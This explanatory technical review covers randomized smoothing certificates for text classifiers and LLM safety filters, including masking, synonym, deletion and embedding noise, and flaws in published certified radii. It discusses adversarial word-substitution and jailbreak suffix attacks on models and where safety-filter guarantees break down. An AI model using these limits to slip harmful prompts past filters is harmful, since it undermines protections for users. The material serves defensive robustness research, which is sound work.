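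They give the example of a text with one positive word, "love", and otherwise neutral words. If the noise hides less than half of the text, "love" is visible in most copies and the smoothed model gets the right answer, but if an attacker replaces "love", the replacement is visible in most copies too. If the noise hides more than half, the replacement is hidden in most copies, but so is "love" in the original text. No masking rate can certify such a text unless the model would have guessed "positive" anyway. This seems right, because changing the only word that carries the sentiment can change the sentiment.

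RanMASK also made attacks harder in practice. TextFooler, a program that searches for synonyms that make a model misclassify text, reduced an undefended RoBERTa to 15.8% accuracy on AG News. With RanMASK hiding 90% of the words, accuracy under attack was 55.1%. Part of this gain came from counting votes, which gives TextFooler less feedback. TextFooler looks for replacements that lower the model's score for the right answer, but the vote count often stays the same when the underlying scores change. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores instead, accuracy under the same attack was 42.7%.

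In the attack tests on SST-2, only 30% of the words were hidden, because hiding more lowered accuracy too much. The vote raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.4% to 12.9%. A variant that was more likely to hide words that had low probability under a language model, on the theory that an attacker had probably put them there, reached 23.4%. The certificate doesn't cover this variant, because its derivation requires the hidden positions to be chosen in the same random way for the original and attacked texts, and here the attacker's words influence which positions are hidden.

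Researchers still use the method. *RobustMask* (2025) adapts it to models that rank documents for a search. *CertMoE* (2026) studies language models that use only part of their network for each token, and uses RanMASK as one of its two baselines. *CertMoE* certifies only 100 texts per dataset because of the computation required.

### The correction factor

RanMASK's published radii do not come from the condition p_A − (1 − overlap) > 1/2. Zeng and colleagues loosened it. The original condition allows for the possibility that f answered A on every copy that shows one of the words the attacker will change. Usually f was already wrong on some of those copies, and an attacker can't take away votes that A never had. Let q be the probability that f answers A on an original copy, given that at least one of those words is visible. Then p_A falls by at most

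q × (1 − overlap).

This inequality is correct, and q is at most 1, so it can only help. The difficulty is that q depends on which words the attacker will change. Zeng and colleagues estimated it by choosing the changed positions at random, many times over, and averaging. The average came out almost equal to p_A, so they used p_A in place of q. The condition then simplifies to

p_A × overlap > 1/2.

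In the 20-word sentence with 4 words visible, this lowers the p_A required to certify one change from 0.70 to 0.625, and two changes from 0.868 to 0.792. At p_A = 0.8, the certified radius therefore rises from one word to two.

Chen and colleagues object that RanMASK estimates the factor without allowing for error. Its procedure replaces p_A with a lower bound where p_A appears on its own, but uses the raw share of votes as the factor. A valid certificate would also need an upper bound on the factor, and the two bounds would have to share the permitted probability of error. According to Chen and colleagues, the result is then the same as with no factor.

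There is also a simpler problem that more sampling would not fix, which is that an average over random positions is of little use against an attacker who chooses the positions. Suppose a 20-word review contains the word "love" and the noise keeps 4 words. "Love" is visible in 20% of the copies, and f answers "positive" on all of them. On the other 80%, f answers "positive" 56.25% of the time. So p_A is 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65, which is above 0.625, and the loosened condition certifies one change. Now the attacker replaces "love" with a word that makes f answer "negative" wherever it is visible. "Positive" keeps only the 0.45 from the other copies and loses the vote, so the certificate was false. For this word q is 1, not 0.65. The condition without the factor requires a p_A of 0.70 and would not have certified the text.

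A sound version of the factor would use the largest q over every set of words the attacker might choose. A 20-word sentence has 20 such sets for one change, 190 for two and 15,504 for five, and each needs its own bound. This might be worth doing for one or two changes in a short sentence, especially if the defender can check every copy. It could not extend the radius past the point where the overlap drops to one half, because the only votes an attack cannot change come from copies that hide every changed word.

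Zhang and colleagues state the masking theorem with a factor of either 1, as in Levine and Feizi's proof, or about p_A, as in RanMASK. Anyone comparing certified radii for text needs to know which factor was used to compute them.

### Checking published radii

The overlap gives a quick test of any certificate based on masking and a majority vote. Take the share of words hidden, raise it to the power of the claimed radius, and see whether the result exceeds one half. (For a fixed number of visible words the exact overlap is slightly lower, so this test errs in the certificate's favour.)

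Several of the radii reported for RanMASK don't meet the requirement that the overlap exceed one half. On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 1 with 20%, 30% and 40% of the words hidden. With 20% hidden, the attacker's word is visible in 80% of the copies, so at most 20% of the votes are guaranteed to survive. On AG News, they report a radius of 2 with 60% hidden, where the overlap is about 0.36. The correction factor can't explain these results, since it doesn't change that requirement.

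The likely explanation is an error in the printed procedure, which increases the number of changed words one at a time until the condition fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. If the experiments followed the printed procedure, every reported radius is one too high. The headline results of five words on AG News and two on SST-2 would fall to four and one, before any reduction for the correction factor. The figures in the table are best read as upper limits on what RanMASK certified.

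*MaskPure* (2024), a later, related defence, has the same problem because it estimates its certificates in the same way. It reports a median radius of 1 on AG News with only 10% of the words hidden, and presents this as equal to RanMASK's result with 40% hidden, but the correct radius is zero in both cases.

A certificate for jailbreak defences that appeared in February 2026 contains a different error. It compares the winning answer with the runner-up, which is a legitimate alternative to comparing it with one half. At worst, every copy that shows a changed word switches from A to the runner-up, B. Then p_A falls by 1 − overlap and p_B rises by the same amount, so A stays ahead if

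p_A − p_B > 2(1 − overlap).

Levine and Feizi proved this condition in 2019, but used the simpler one in their experiments because bounding the probability of every answer at once adds sampling error. The 2026 proof also reaches the 2019 condition. But its right-hand side multiplies out to 2 − 2 × overlap, and the theorem and the algorithm have 1 − 2 × overlap instead. The mistake is easy to miss because, when the overlap is zero, the wrong condition requires a margin above 1, which is impossible, as it should be.

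At the setting that the 2026 work recommends, the noise keeps 70% of the words. For one changed word:

- The overlap is 0.3.
- The correct condition requires a margin above 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4.
- The mistaken condition requires a margin above 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

A margin can't exceed 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities, so no text can be certified against even one changed word. Under the mistaken condition, a vote of 71% to 29% is enough for a certificate, even though the attacker's word is visible in 70% of the copies and could change the vote in every one of them.

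The reported median radius at this setting is 8, but a correct certificate for eight changes would require the noise to keep no more than about 8% of the words. The mistaken condition doesn't give a radius of 8 either. With 70% of the words visible, the overlap for eight changes is at most 0.3⁸, or about 0.00007, so the mistaken condition requires a margin above 0.99987. With the 100,000 copies and 0.1% chance of error used in the experiments, even a unanimous vote establishes a margin of only 0.99986.

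## Other kinds of noise for text, and the best bound each allows

Masking must hide most of a text to protect it against a few replaced words, and it works poorly against insertions. Neither limit applies to smoothing in general. A certificate requires only that the original and attacked texts produce the same altered copies often enough, so a defender worried about one kind of change can choose noise that makes texts differing in that way hard to tell apart.

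### Synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) assumes that the attacker can replace every word of the text at once, but only with synonyms from a list that the defender also has. Two words count as synonyms if their embeddings in GloVe, a public collection, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

The noise independently replaces each word with a random one from a set of up to K related words, including the word itself. To build the set, Ye and colleagues follow chains of synonyms from the word and keep the K closest words they reach. Suppose the sets for "related" and "connected" each contain 100 words and have 90 in common. A noisy copy of either text then has one of the shared words in that position with probability 0.9, so the overlap for swapping "related" with "connected" is 0.9.

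For several swaps the overlaps multiply, and the defender assumes the worst synonym for each word. The rest is the same argument as for masking. Ye and colleagues compare the winning answer with the runner-up, so the answer is safe if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − overlap).

It may seem surprising that this certifies anything when the attacker can change every word. In a 200-word review with an overlap of 0.99 per word, the total overlap is only 0.13. But the overlap for a word can be exactly 1. If a chain of synonyms contains fewer than K words altogether, every word on it gets the same set, and the noise erases all difference between them. The smoothed model then can't tell which of those words the text originally contained. Raising K makes this happen more often, but it also brings in words with more distant meanings. Ye and colleagues measured the effect with a small network that labels IMDB film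 reviews as positive or negative:

| K | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

In 2020, Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT as the base model and K = 100. An undefended BERT classified 91% of reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under one synonym attack. Computing the certificate requires only queries to the model, although Ye and colleagues first trained BERT's top layer on noisy reviews.

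The certified accuracy is so high because the threat model is narrow. It excludes typos and words that are synonyms in the attacker's thesaurus but not in the defender's. Ye and colleagues suggest adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set, but left this for future work. But a good synonym list avoids most of the mistakes forced by certifying "more" and "fewer" together. Research on synonym swaps continues, and *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies large language models against them.

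### Insertions and deletions

The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies against such edits by deleting each word independently with probability p and closing up the gaps. If an attacker turns "the film was good" into "honestly the film was good", any copy without "honestly" could also have come from the original. Masking "honestly" would instead leave a placeholder, so the copy would still be one word longer than the original.

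Deletion noise turns out to be enough for all three kinds of edit, because it can cut both texts down to the words they have in common. Suppose the attacker makes a insertions, b deletions and s substitutions. The original then has b + s words that the common part lacks, and the noise deletes all of them with probability p^(b+s). On the resulting copies, f gave the right answer with a total probability of at least p_A − (1 − p^(b+s)). The attacked text has a + s words outside the common part, so it produces each of these copies with p^(a−b) times the probability. The right answer's share after the attack is therefore at least

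p^(a−b) × (p_A − 1 + p^(b+s)).

Substitutions are the worst case. For r edits of any kind, a majority vote is safe if

p_A − (1 − p^r) > 1/2,

which is the masking condition with p as the probability of hiding each word. So for the same p_A, deletion noise gives the same radius as independent masking and covers insertions and deletions as well.

If the attacker can only delete words, the condition becomes 1 − (1 − p_A)/p^r > 1/2, which is much easier to meet. With p = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99, the certificate covers 6 edits of any kind but 37 deletions. This is because every copy of the attacker's shortened text could also have come from the original, so a nearly unanimous vote on the original is strong evidence about those copies.

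This bound may not be the best possible. Huang and colleagues could not apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma because the set of texts within a given edit distance is too irregularly shaped, so they used a valid but looser argument.

They tested the method on malware rather than language. Their base model, MalConv, reads a program file as a string of bytes and labels it harmless or malicious. Without smoothing, it was 98.9% accurate. The last column below gives the largest radius the condition allows when the vote is unanimous.

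| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

These radii pass the overlap test that some of the published masking results fail. They are also nearly as large as the noise permits, because program files are so repetitive that the detector still works with 99.5% of the bytes deleted. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the test set. Lowering the decision threshold for "malicious" raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. As with SAFER, computing the certificate requires only queries to the model, but Huang and colleagues trained the base model on files with bytes deleted.

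A sentence and an article can tolerate different amounts of deletion, so Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who adds words also changes the rate. *AdaptDel* reports that, on four language tasks, the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that is only about five more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of texts covered by a few million.

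### Noise on the embeddings

Some attacks are cheap for the attacker but expensive in edit distance. Moving a block of words to another place can take many edits, although the attacker has added nothing. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, cite an attack that shuffles a few neighbouring words and lowers BERT's accuracy by 15.4% on average. They describe every attack as a reordering of positions combined with a change to the embeddings, and match a different noise to each of four operations:

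| Attack | Noise | What the radius measures |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely | Distance between synonyms (ℓ1) |
| Reordering | Random reordering | Total movement of words (ℓ1) |
| Insertion | Gaussian noise on embeddings | Distance between embeddings (ℓ2) |
| Deletion | Setting random embeddings to zero | Number of words deleted (ℓ0) |

The noise for synonyms differs from SAFER's, which treats all the words in a set as equally likely. For insertions, the certificate has the same form as Cohen and colleagues' result for images, and Zhang, Hong and colleagues say it can also cover the other three operations. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across five known attacks, three datasets and two kinds of model.

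The strength of this guarantee depends on which word changes fall within the embedding radius. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (2024), rely on synonyms usually having nearby embeddings, so that Gaussian noise can hide a synonym swap. Other pairs of words may be far apart, and the *AdaptDel* paper objects that certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover even a single arbitrary edit.

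Embedding noise also requires more than query access to the model. A company that sells access to a closed model accepts text, which its software converts into embeddings. Adding Gaussian noise to the embedding of "related" gives a list of numbers that doesn't match any word's embedding, so a customer can't send it. The noise has to go in after the model's first layer, which only the company, or someone running a model with public weights, can do. The defender doesn't need to retrain or analyse the remaining layers, but must be able to feed numbers into them.

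### One calculation for every kind of noise

All these certificates depend on the fewest right answers that could remain after an attack, given p_A. Chen and colleagues showed that one calculation finds this minimum for any noise distribution. They treat it as a *knapsack problem*, the standard problem of choosing which items to pack in a bag, given their weights and values.

Each possible altered copy z is an item whose weight is p(z|x), the probability that the noise turns the original text x into z, and whose value is p(z|x_adv), the same probability for the attacked text x_adv. Packing an item means that the model f answers correctly on that copy, and packing half of it means that f answers correctly half the time. The total weight must equal p_A, the probability that f is right on an altered copy of x. The total value is the probability that f is right on an altered copy of x_adv, so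 the worst model is the packing with the lowest total value.

Suppose a text consists of one word, "related", in a language with only three words. The noise keeps the word with probability 0.6 and otherwise replaces it with one of the other two at random. The attacker changes "related" to "connected".

| Altered copy | Weight | Value | Value ÷ weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| related | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
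| unrelated | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| connected | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

Filling the bag with the lowest total value means taking items in increasing order of value divided by weight, and splitting the last one if it doesn't fit. Any other packing of the same weight replaces some of these items with ones that have more value per unit of weight. If p_A is 0.9, the bag for the worst model holds all of "related", all of "unrelated" and half of "connected", for a total value of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. At least 70% of copies must therefore still get the right answer after the attack.

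This is the Neyman–Pearson argument with sums instead of integrals. For Gaussian noise, the items are all possible images, and the ratio of value to weight is the density ratio from the 2019 proof. The worst packing is therefore the same half-space, which gives the same radius.

The defender also has to allow for every attack of a given size, and in principle each attack needs its own knapsack problem. For Gaussian noise, masking and uniform replacement, all attacks of the same size give the same weights and values with different labels, so one calculation covers them all. Positions the attacker leaves unchanged affect an item's weight and value equally and cancel in the ratio, so the length of the text matters only through p_A.

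As with Gaussian noise, the knapsack bound is the best possible from p_A alone, because f could be the model that the packing describes. Ye and colleagues had proved the same for their synonym bound. RS-Del is the exception, because it uses a shortcut instead of the knapsack. The knapsack would give the best bound there too, but Huang and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute for edit distance.

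A better bound therefore requires more information about f. Chen and colleagues use the fact that many detectors output only yes or no, and always the same answer for the same text, so they can't split an item. Suppose p_A is 0.4 in the three-word example, which could still be enough for a safety filter with a low threshold. If splitting is allowed, the worst model takes two-thirds of "related", for a value of 0.13. Without splitting, the only items that add up to 0.4 are "unrelated" and "connected", which have a total value of 0.8, so the guarantee rises from 13% to 80%.

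In practice the gain is likely to be much smaller. A long text has so many copies that each one weighs almost nothing, so splitting one hardly matters. The yes-or-no bound also needs the exact value of p_A, while sampling provides only a lower bound on it. A lower bound is enough for the ordinary knapsack, where a higher p_A always gives a higher guarantee, but without splitting, a higher p_A can give a lower guarantee. In the example, a p_A of 0.6 guarantees only 20%, because the worst model can then pack "related" by itself. A defender who knows only that p_A is at least 0.4 has to allow for this case, so the guarantee falls from 80% to 20%, not far above the 13% for a model that can split items.

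### Masking against random replacement

When the noise hides each token independently with probability β, there are only two kinds of item. Suppose the attacker changes d tokens. If a copy still shows any of the original tokens in those positions, the attacked text can't produce it, so its value is zero. These copies have a total weight of 1 − β^d, and the worst model packs them first. The remaining copies hide all d positions, and their value equals their weight. The share of right answers after the attack is therefore at least

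p_A − (1 − β^d),

or zero if this is negative. Since p_A can't exceed 1, the guarantee can never exceed β^d. For a decision threshold τ, the certified radius is the largest whole number d that is no greater than log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β. (When the noise keeps a fixed number of words instead, the overlap replaces β^d.)

With β = 0.25, a common choice for certifying safety filters, the limit β^d is 25% for one changed token, 1.6% for three and 0.1% for five. A majority vote certifies nothing at this setting, and only filters with very low thresholds have a certified radius.

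*Uniform replacement* swaps a token for a random one from the whole vocabulary instead of hiding it. The three-word example used this noise with β = 0.4, and a p_A of 0.9 guaranteed 0.7 after the attack. Masking with the same β and p_A guarantees only 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Uniform replacement does better because the original text can produce every copy that the attacked text can, including copies that show the attacker's word, so p_A partly reflects how f responds to that word. If the vote is truly unanimous, f must be right on every possible text, and no attack of any size can succeed.

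Chen and colleagues prove that this advantage holds in general. At the same β, threshold and p_A, uniform replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking. The copies in which the noise has replaced all d of the changed tokens have a total weight of β^d. In those positions, none of these copies resembles the original more than it resembles the attacked text, so their value is at least equal to their weight. The items with less value than weight therefore weigh at most 1 − β^d together. Under masking, items of exactly that total weight have zero value. Uniform replacement therefore leaves the worst model with no more of these low-value items than masking does, and their value is above zero.

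The proof also shows why the advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows. Half of all replacements land on the attacker's word when the vocabulary has three words, but almost none do when it has 50,000. At that size, for one changed token, β = 0.4 and p_A = 0.9, uniform replacement guarantees 0.300008, compared with 0.3 for masking. The unlimited radius is just as hard to use. For one changed token, the extra protection begins only when p_A is within about 0.000008 of 1, and a defender would need more than 860,000 copies, all in agreement, to establish that at a 0.1% chance of error. Noise on single letters or bytes, with an alphabet of 100 or 256, would keep more of the advantage.

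The theorem compares the two kinds of noise at the same p_A, but p_A usually differs between them. The model can see where a placeholder has replaced a word, but it can mistake a random word for part of the message. With a safety filter built on Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues certified robustness to an average of 1.82 changed tokens under masking and 1.54 under uniform replacement. For language models with large vocabularies, the difference between the two formulas is too small to matter, so the better noise is whichever one the model handles best.

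### Noise on two things at once

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) combines discrete and continuous noise in one certificate, because counting changed tokens treats every replacement as equally severe. The method keeps a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Its certificate accounts for both the number of changed tokens and how far their embeddings have moved. To handle suffix attacks, the method pads the prompt with dummy tokens, so that an added suffix replaces padding and the length stays fixed.

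A rough calculation shows how much embedding noise can add to masking. Masking alone gives no guarantee for copies in which the attacker's token is visible, so if one changed token is visible in 20% of copies, p_A could fall by 0.2. If the new embedding is only a fifth of a standard deviation of the noise from the old one, the two noise distributions overlap by 92%, and p_A can fall by at most 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.016. The benefit shrinks as the distance between the embeddings grows, and suffix optimisation doesn't favour nearby tokens. The finer certificate should therefore help most against small changes in wording. It also requires more than query access to the model, for the reason already given.

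Delattre and colleagues combine noise on text with noise on pictures. They study safety filters that read both, because a harmless caption and a harmless picture can be hateful together. Certifying the text and the picture separately and then combining the two results is not valid, because each certificate assumes that the other input is unchanged. An attacker who changes both can stay within the limit of each certificate and still exceed the margin they share.

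Their solution is a single knapsack over pairs of altered texts and altered pictures. The ratio of value to weight for a pair is the product of the ratios for its text and its picture. A text distribution on its own produces many ties between items, but the Gaussian factor breaks them, so a computer can find the cut-off with a simple one-dimensional search. If the text noise is masking, the theorem reduces to a formula that is easy to check by hand. After d changed tokens and a change of length ε to the picture, the share of right answers is at least

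β^d × Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ ), where s = (p_A − 1 + β^d) / β^d.

Here s is the lowest share of right answers that f could have among the copies that hide all the changed tokens. With β = 0.8, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.95 and a majority vote, the formula gives these limits:

| Tokens changed | Largest certified change to the picture |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | none |

Separate certificates would allow two changed tokens or a picture change of 0.82. An attacker who changed two tokens and also changed the picture by 0.8 could reduce the right answer's share to 27%.

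Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a public safety filter for text and pictures, with 400 memes that it flagged only when it saw picture and text together. They averaged over the 100 memes for which at least one method certified something. Against a suffix attack, the hybrid certificate covered 3.07 added tokens on average, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that ignores changes to the picture. With one added token, it covered picture changes up to 3.76, compared with 3.99 for one that ignores changes to the text. These reductions are fairly small, but when the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the prompt, certifying both together reduced the average from 1.02 tokens to 0.33.

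These figures depend on a decision threshold of 0.000046, which means the smoothed filter flags an input if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe. The defender would need about 100,000 copies, all judged safe, to establish with 99% confidence that a harmless meme falls below this threshold. Certification used 10,000 copies and took about 500 seconds per meme on an H100, a fast data-centre processor, compared with 156 seconds for the picture alone.

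Delattre and colleagues chose uniform replacement over masking for suffixes because the masking guarantee shrinks as β^d. For a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the theorem of Chen and colleagues implies that this choice barely changes the bound. Unlike adding noise to embeddings, uniform replacement doesn't require access to the model's internals. Customers of a closed model can send it noisy images but not noisy embeddings.

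## Why accuracy under noise limits the guarantee

A certificate converts p_A into a radius, and p_A is measured on noised text. A language model can therefore be right on every clean text in a test set and still get no certificates, if it fails when the noise hides part of the text. Zhang and colleagues warn that masking the input of an ordinary language model often gives a small radius because the model was not trained to do the task with words missing.

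The defender can make the task easier by hiding fewer words, but then the attacker's words are visible in more copies. Suppose a safety filter has a threshold close to zero and the noise hides each token with probability β. The masking guarantee for d changed tokens then amounts to

1 − p_A < β^d.

The left side is the share of copies on which f fails, and the right side is the overlap. More noise raises both, and the certificate depends on which is larger.

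### Why pictures need a lower p_A

With Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 and a majority vote, a p_A of 0.6 gives a certified radius of 0.13. Under masking with β = 0.1, a p_A of 0.9 doesn't certify the prompt against a single changed token, because that token is visible in 90% of the copies, and these could be the same 90% that the filter got right. This is true even if the filter flags a prompt when only one copy in 22,000 looks harmful.

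Changes to an image can be arbitrarily small, so any lead in the vote protects against some sufficiently small change. The smallest possible change to a text is one token, so a narrow lead may not protect against any change.

Chen and colleagues trace the difference to the overlap. On an ImageNet picture, Gaussian noise with σ = 1 gives an overlap of 80% for a typical attack of ℓ2 length 0.5. For text with β = 0.1, the overlap is 10% for one changed token, 1% for two and 0.1% for three. The image noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 388, 776 times that of the attack, but this ratio overstates the advantage because only the noise along the direction of the attack helps to hide it.

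The next table gives the certified radius under masking for a threshold of 0.000046, as Chen and colleagues calculated it.

| p_A | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9999 | 3 | 6 |

At β = 0.1, each additional token requires f to fail about ten times less often, and a higher threshold lowers the allowed failure rate further. Chen and colleagues tested three filters on 50 harmful requests at β = 0.1, and the lower bounds on p_A averaged 0.951. The average certified radius was 1.64 tokens at a threshold of 0.000046 and 0.89 tokens at 1%. At 10% it was zero, because the guaranteed share can't exceed the overlap.

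### The best noise level

Suppose a harmful request contains four keywords, and a filter recognises it whenever at least two of them are visible. The filter fails on a copy if the noise hides three or four keywords, which happens with probability 4β³(1 − β) + β⁴. With the same threshold of 0.000046:

| β | Copies on which the filter fails | Overlap for two changes | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
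| 0.001 | almost none | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 0.01% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 1% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 6% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 25% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 74% | 56% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81% | 0 |

The best settings for β are between 0.001 and 0.9. At the low end, the filter is almost perfect, but the overlap for two changes is below the threshold. At the high end, there is plenty of overlap, but the filter can't recognise the request.

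Chen and colleagues measured the upper part of this range for a filter built on Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, and had another model fill in the gaps before the filter read each copy. The average certified radius, in tokens, was:

| β | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0 |
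| Uniform replacement | 1.54 | 1.06 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to sparse keywords. AdvBench requests are short, and one or two words often carry the harmful meaning. One request asked for instructions to "hack into" a corporate network. After noise altered the text, the repaired copy had "log into" instead, so nothing harmful was left to detect.

On news topics, RanMASK's reported radius grew with the noise, which seems to contradict these results. Much of the difference comes from the threshold. RanMASK uses a majority vote, which would certify nothing at β = 0.1 and needs heavy noise. News items can still be classified under heavy noise because they repeat their topic. In the four-keyword example, a majority vote certifies nothing at any noise level, because the guaranteed share after one change never exceeds 22%.

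The best noise level also varies between texts on the same task. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying several masking rates on each text and using whichever certifies it. But an attack might change which rate is chosen, so the choice would also need a certificate, as it does when a defender picks σ separately for each image.

### The keyword ceiling

Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose loss removes the harmful meaning of a request. Replacing those K tokens makes the request harmless, so a filter that judges meaning correctly must change its answer, and its certified radius is at most K − 1. Chen and colleagues call this the human bound. They annotated the 50 AdvBench requests themselves and found an average bound of 2.12 tokens.

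A filter can have a larger certified radius than this only if it keeps flagging texts that are no longer harmful. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill in the gaps, the average radius under masking rose to 2.76. So for some requests, either the filter is provably too strict or the annotations, which nobody outside the team checked, are wrong.

The noise imposes a limit of its own, because it hides keywords as readily as any other words. It hides all K of them with probability β^K. If f never flags those copies, then

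p_A ≤ 1 − β^K,

even if f is right on every other copy. Under masking, the guaranteed share after d changes is therefore at most

(1 − β^K) − (1 − β^d) = β^d − β^K.

This is zero when d = K, so masking can't certify K changes at any noise level. It can certify K − 1 changes only if β^(K−1) − β^K is at least the threshold. The review whose only positive word is "love" has K = 1, which is why no masking rate could certify it against even one change.

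The argument depends on f failing when all the keywords are missing. A filter that predicts "harmful" from the remaining words can do better, but it will probably also flag harmless requests that contain similar words.

### What happens with longer prompts

A longer text may have more keywords, which raises both limits. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating each AdvBench request up to five times, so that an attacker has to disable every repetition. They calculated the keyword ceiling for uniform replacement with β = 0.25. All figures are average numbers of tokens.

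| Times the request appears | Masking, β = 0.1 | Masking, β = 0.25 | Keyword ceiling | Human limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

The best noise level rises from 0.1 for a single request to 0.25 for repeated ones, since a filter can tolerate losing more words when each appears several times. But the certified radius soon falls behind the human limit. With five repetitions, the human limit is 14.6 tokens and the best certified radius is 6.84.

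Chen and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the noise, which they think becomes more likely to remove the necessary information as a request gets longer. Their own formula points to a different cause. With 15 keywords and β = 0.25, the noise hides all of them in only about one copy in a billion. What shrinks is the overlap. At β = 0.25, it falls below the threshold of 0.000046 after seven changed tokens, and at β = 0.1 after four. No p_A can raise those limits under masking, and the results for five repetitions, 6.84 and 3.88, are nearly there. (The ceiling of 7.96 is above seven because of uniform replacement's slight advantage when p_A is extremely close to 1.)

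p_A limits the radius for short requests, and the overlap limits it for long, repetitive ones. More noise should help with the long requests. At β = 0.5, the masking formula allows a radius of 13 for a request with 15 keywords, if the filter still works with half the tokens missing. Chen and colleagues reported results for the repeated requests only at β = 0.1 and 0.25.

Repetition is also an unusually favourable way to lengthen a text. A real prompt might run to several pages but mention the harmful act only once. Its K and its largest valid radius would then be as small as those of a one-line request.

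### Which tasks tolerate noise

Sentiment and topics are fairly easy to label when words are missing. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested Alpaca, a 2023 language model, without training it on masked text in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. Masking and voting lowered its accuracy from 89% to 84% on the sentiment of film reviews and from 85% to 82% on news topics.

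Instructions are more fragile, at least when the noise acts on characters. Ji and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM, a defence that replaces random characters in a prompt, on Vicuna, a 2023 chat model. They used suffix attacks that had already worked on the undefended model. With 5% or 10% of the characters replaced, the model recognised and refused 86% of the harmful requests. This fell to 74% when 15% of the characters were replaced, and to 24% when 30% were replaced.

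Ji and colleagues explain that, at the highest setting, the model often replied that it didn't understand the request. They did not count this as a refusal, so the three-quarters of attacks that weren't refused did not all succeed. A harmless user would presumably get the same reply. When the noise hid 30% of the words instead, the refusal rate was still 86%. Character noise damages far more words, since a five-letter word has only a 17% chance of keeping all its letters when the noise replaces 30% of characters.

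Arithmetic and code are harder in principle, whatever the model. In the question "What is 48 minus 17?", replacing 48 with 49 changes the right answer, so K is 1 and the largest valid radius is zero. If f can't answer correctly without a particular token, p_A is at most 1 − β, the probability that the token is visible, so the masking guarantee for one change is also zero at every β. The limit on p_A falls further when the answer depends on more tokens. With ten tokens and β = 0.1, all ten are visible in only 35% of copies.

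The same applies to a program whose output changes when "<" becomes "<=", or to an instruction that contains the word "not". A better model doesn't help, because it can't recover the missing token from the rest of the text. If a longer problem states the same fact twice, or context makes a wrong symbol obvious, K is larger and some protection is possible. Smoothing therefore suits tasks with a few broad answers and a lot of redundant evidence for each.

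### Some classes lose more than others

Average accuracy under noise can hide large differences between classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) examined the *decision region* of a class, the set of inputs that receive that label, in image classifiers with Gaussian noise. If one class occupies a small region surrounded by another, noisy copies of inputs near its edge often land outside it and are classified as the surrounding class. The smoothed model's region for the small class therefore shrinks as σ grows. In one toy example, it shrank so far that the smoothed model misclassified every input of the class.

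A one-dimensional example shows this. Let f answer A for numbers between −1 and 1, and B for all others. With σ = 1, the smoothed model answers A between −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.4, the range is −0.47 to 0.47. With σ = 1.5, fewer than half the noisy copies land between −1 and 1 even for 0, so the smoothed model never answers A.

The effect is large in trained networks too. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports that, with σ = 0.12, an image classifier trained on noisy pictures was 92% accurate on its best class and 67% accurate on its worst, cats. With more noise, its accuracy was 68% on ships and 22% on cats. The paper calls this a serious fairness issue that researchers must address before smoothing can be fully used in practice.

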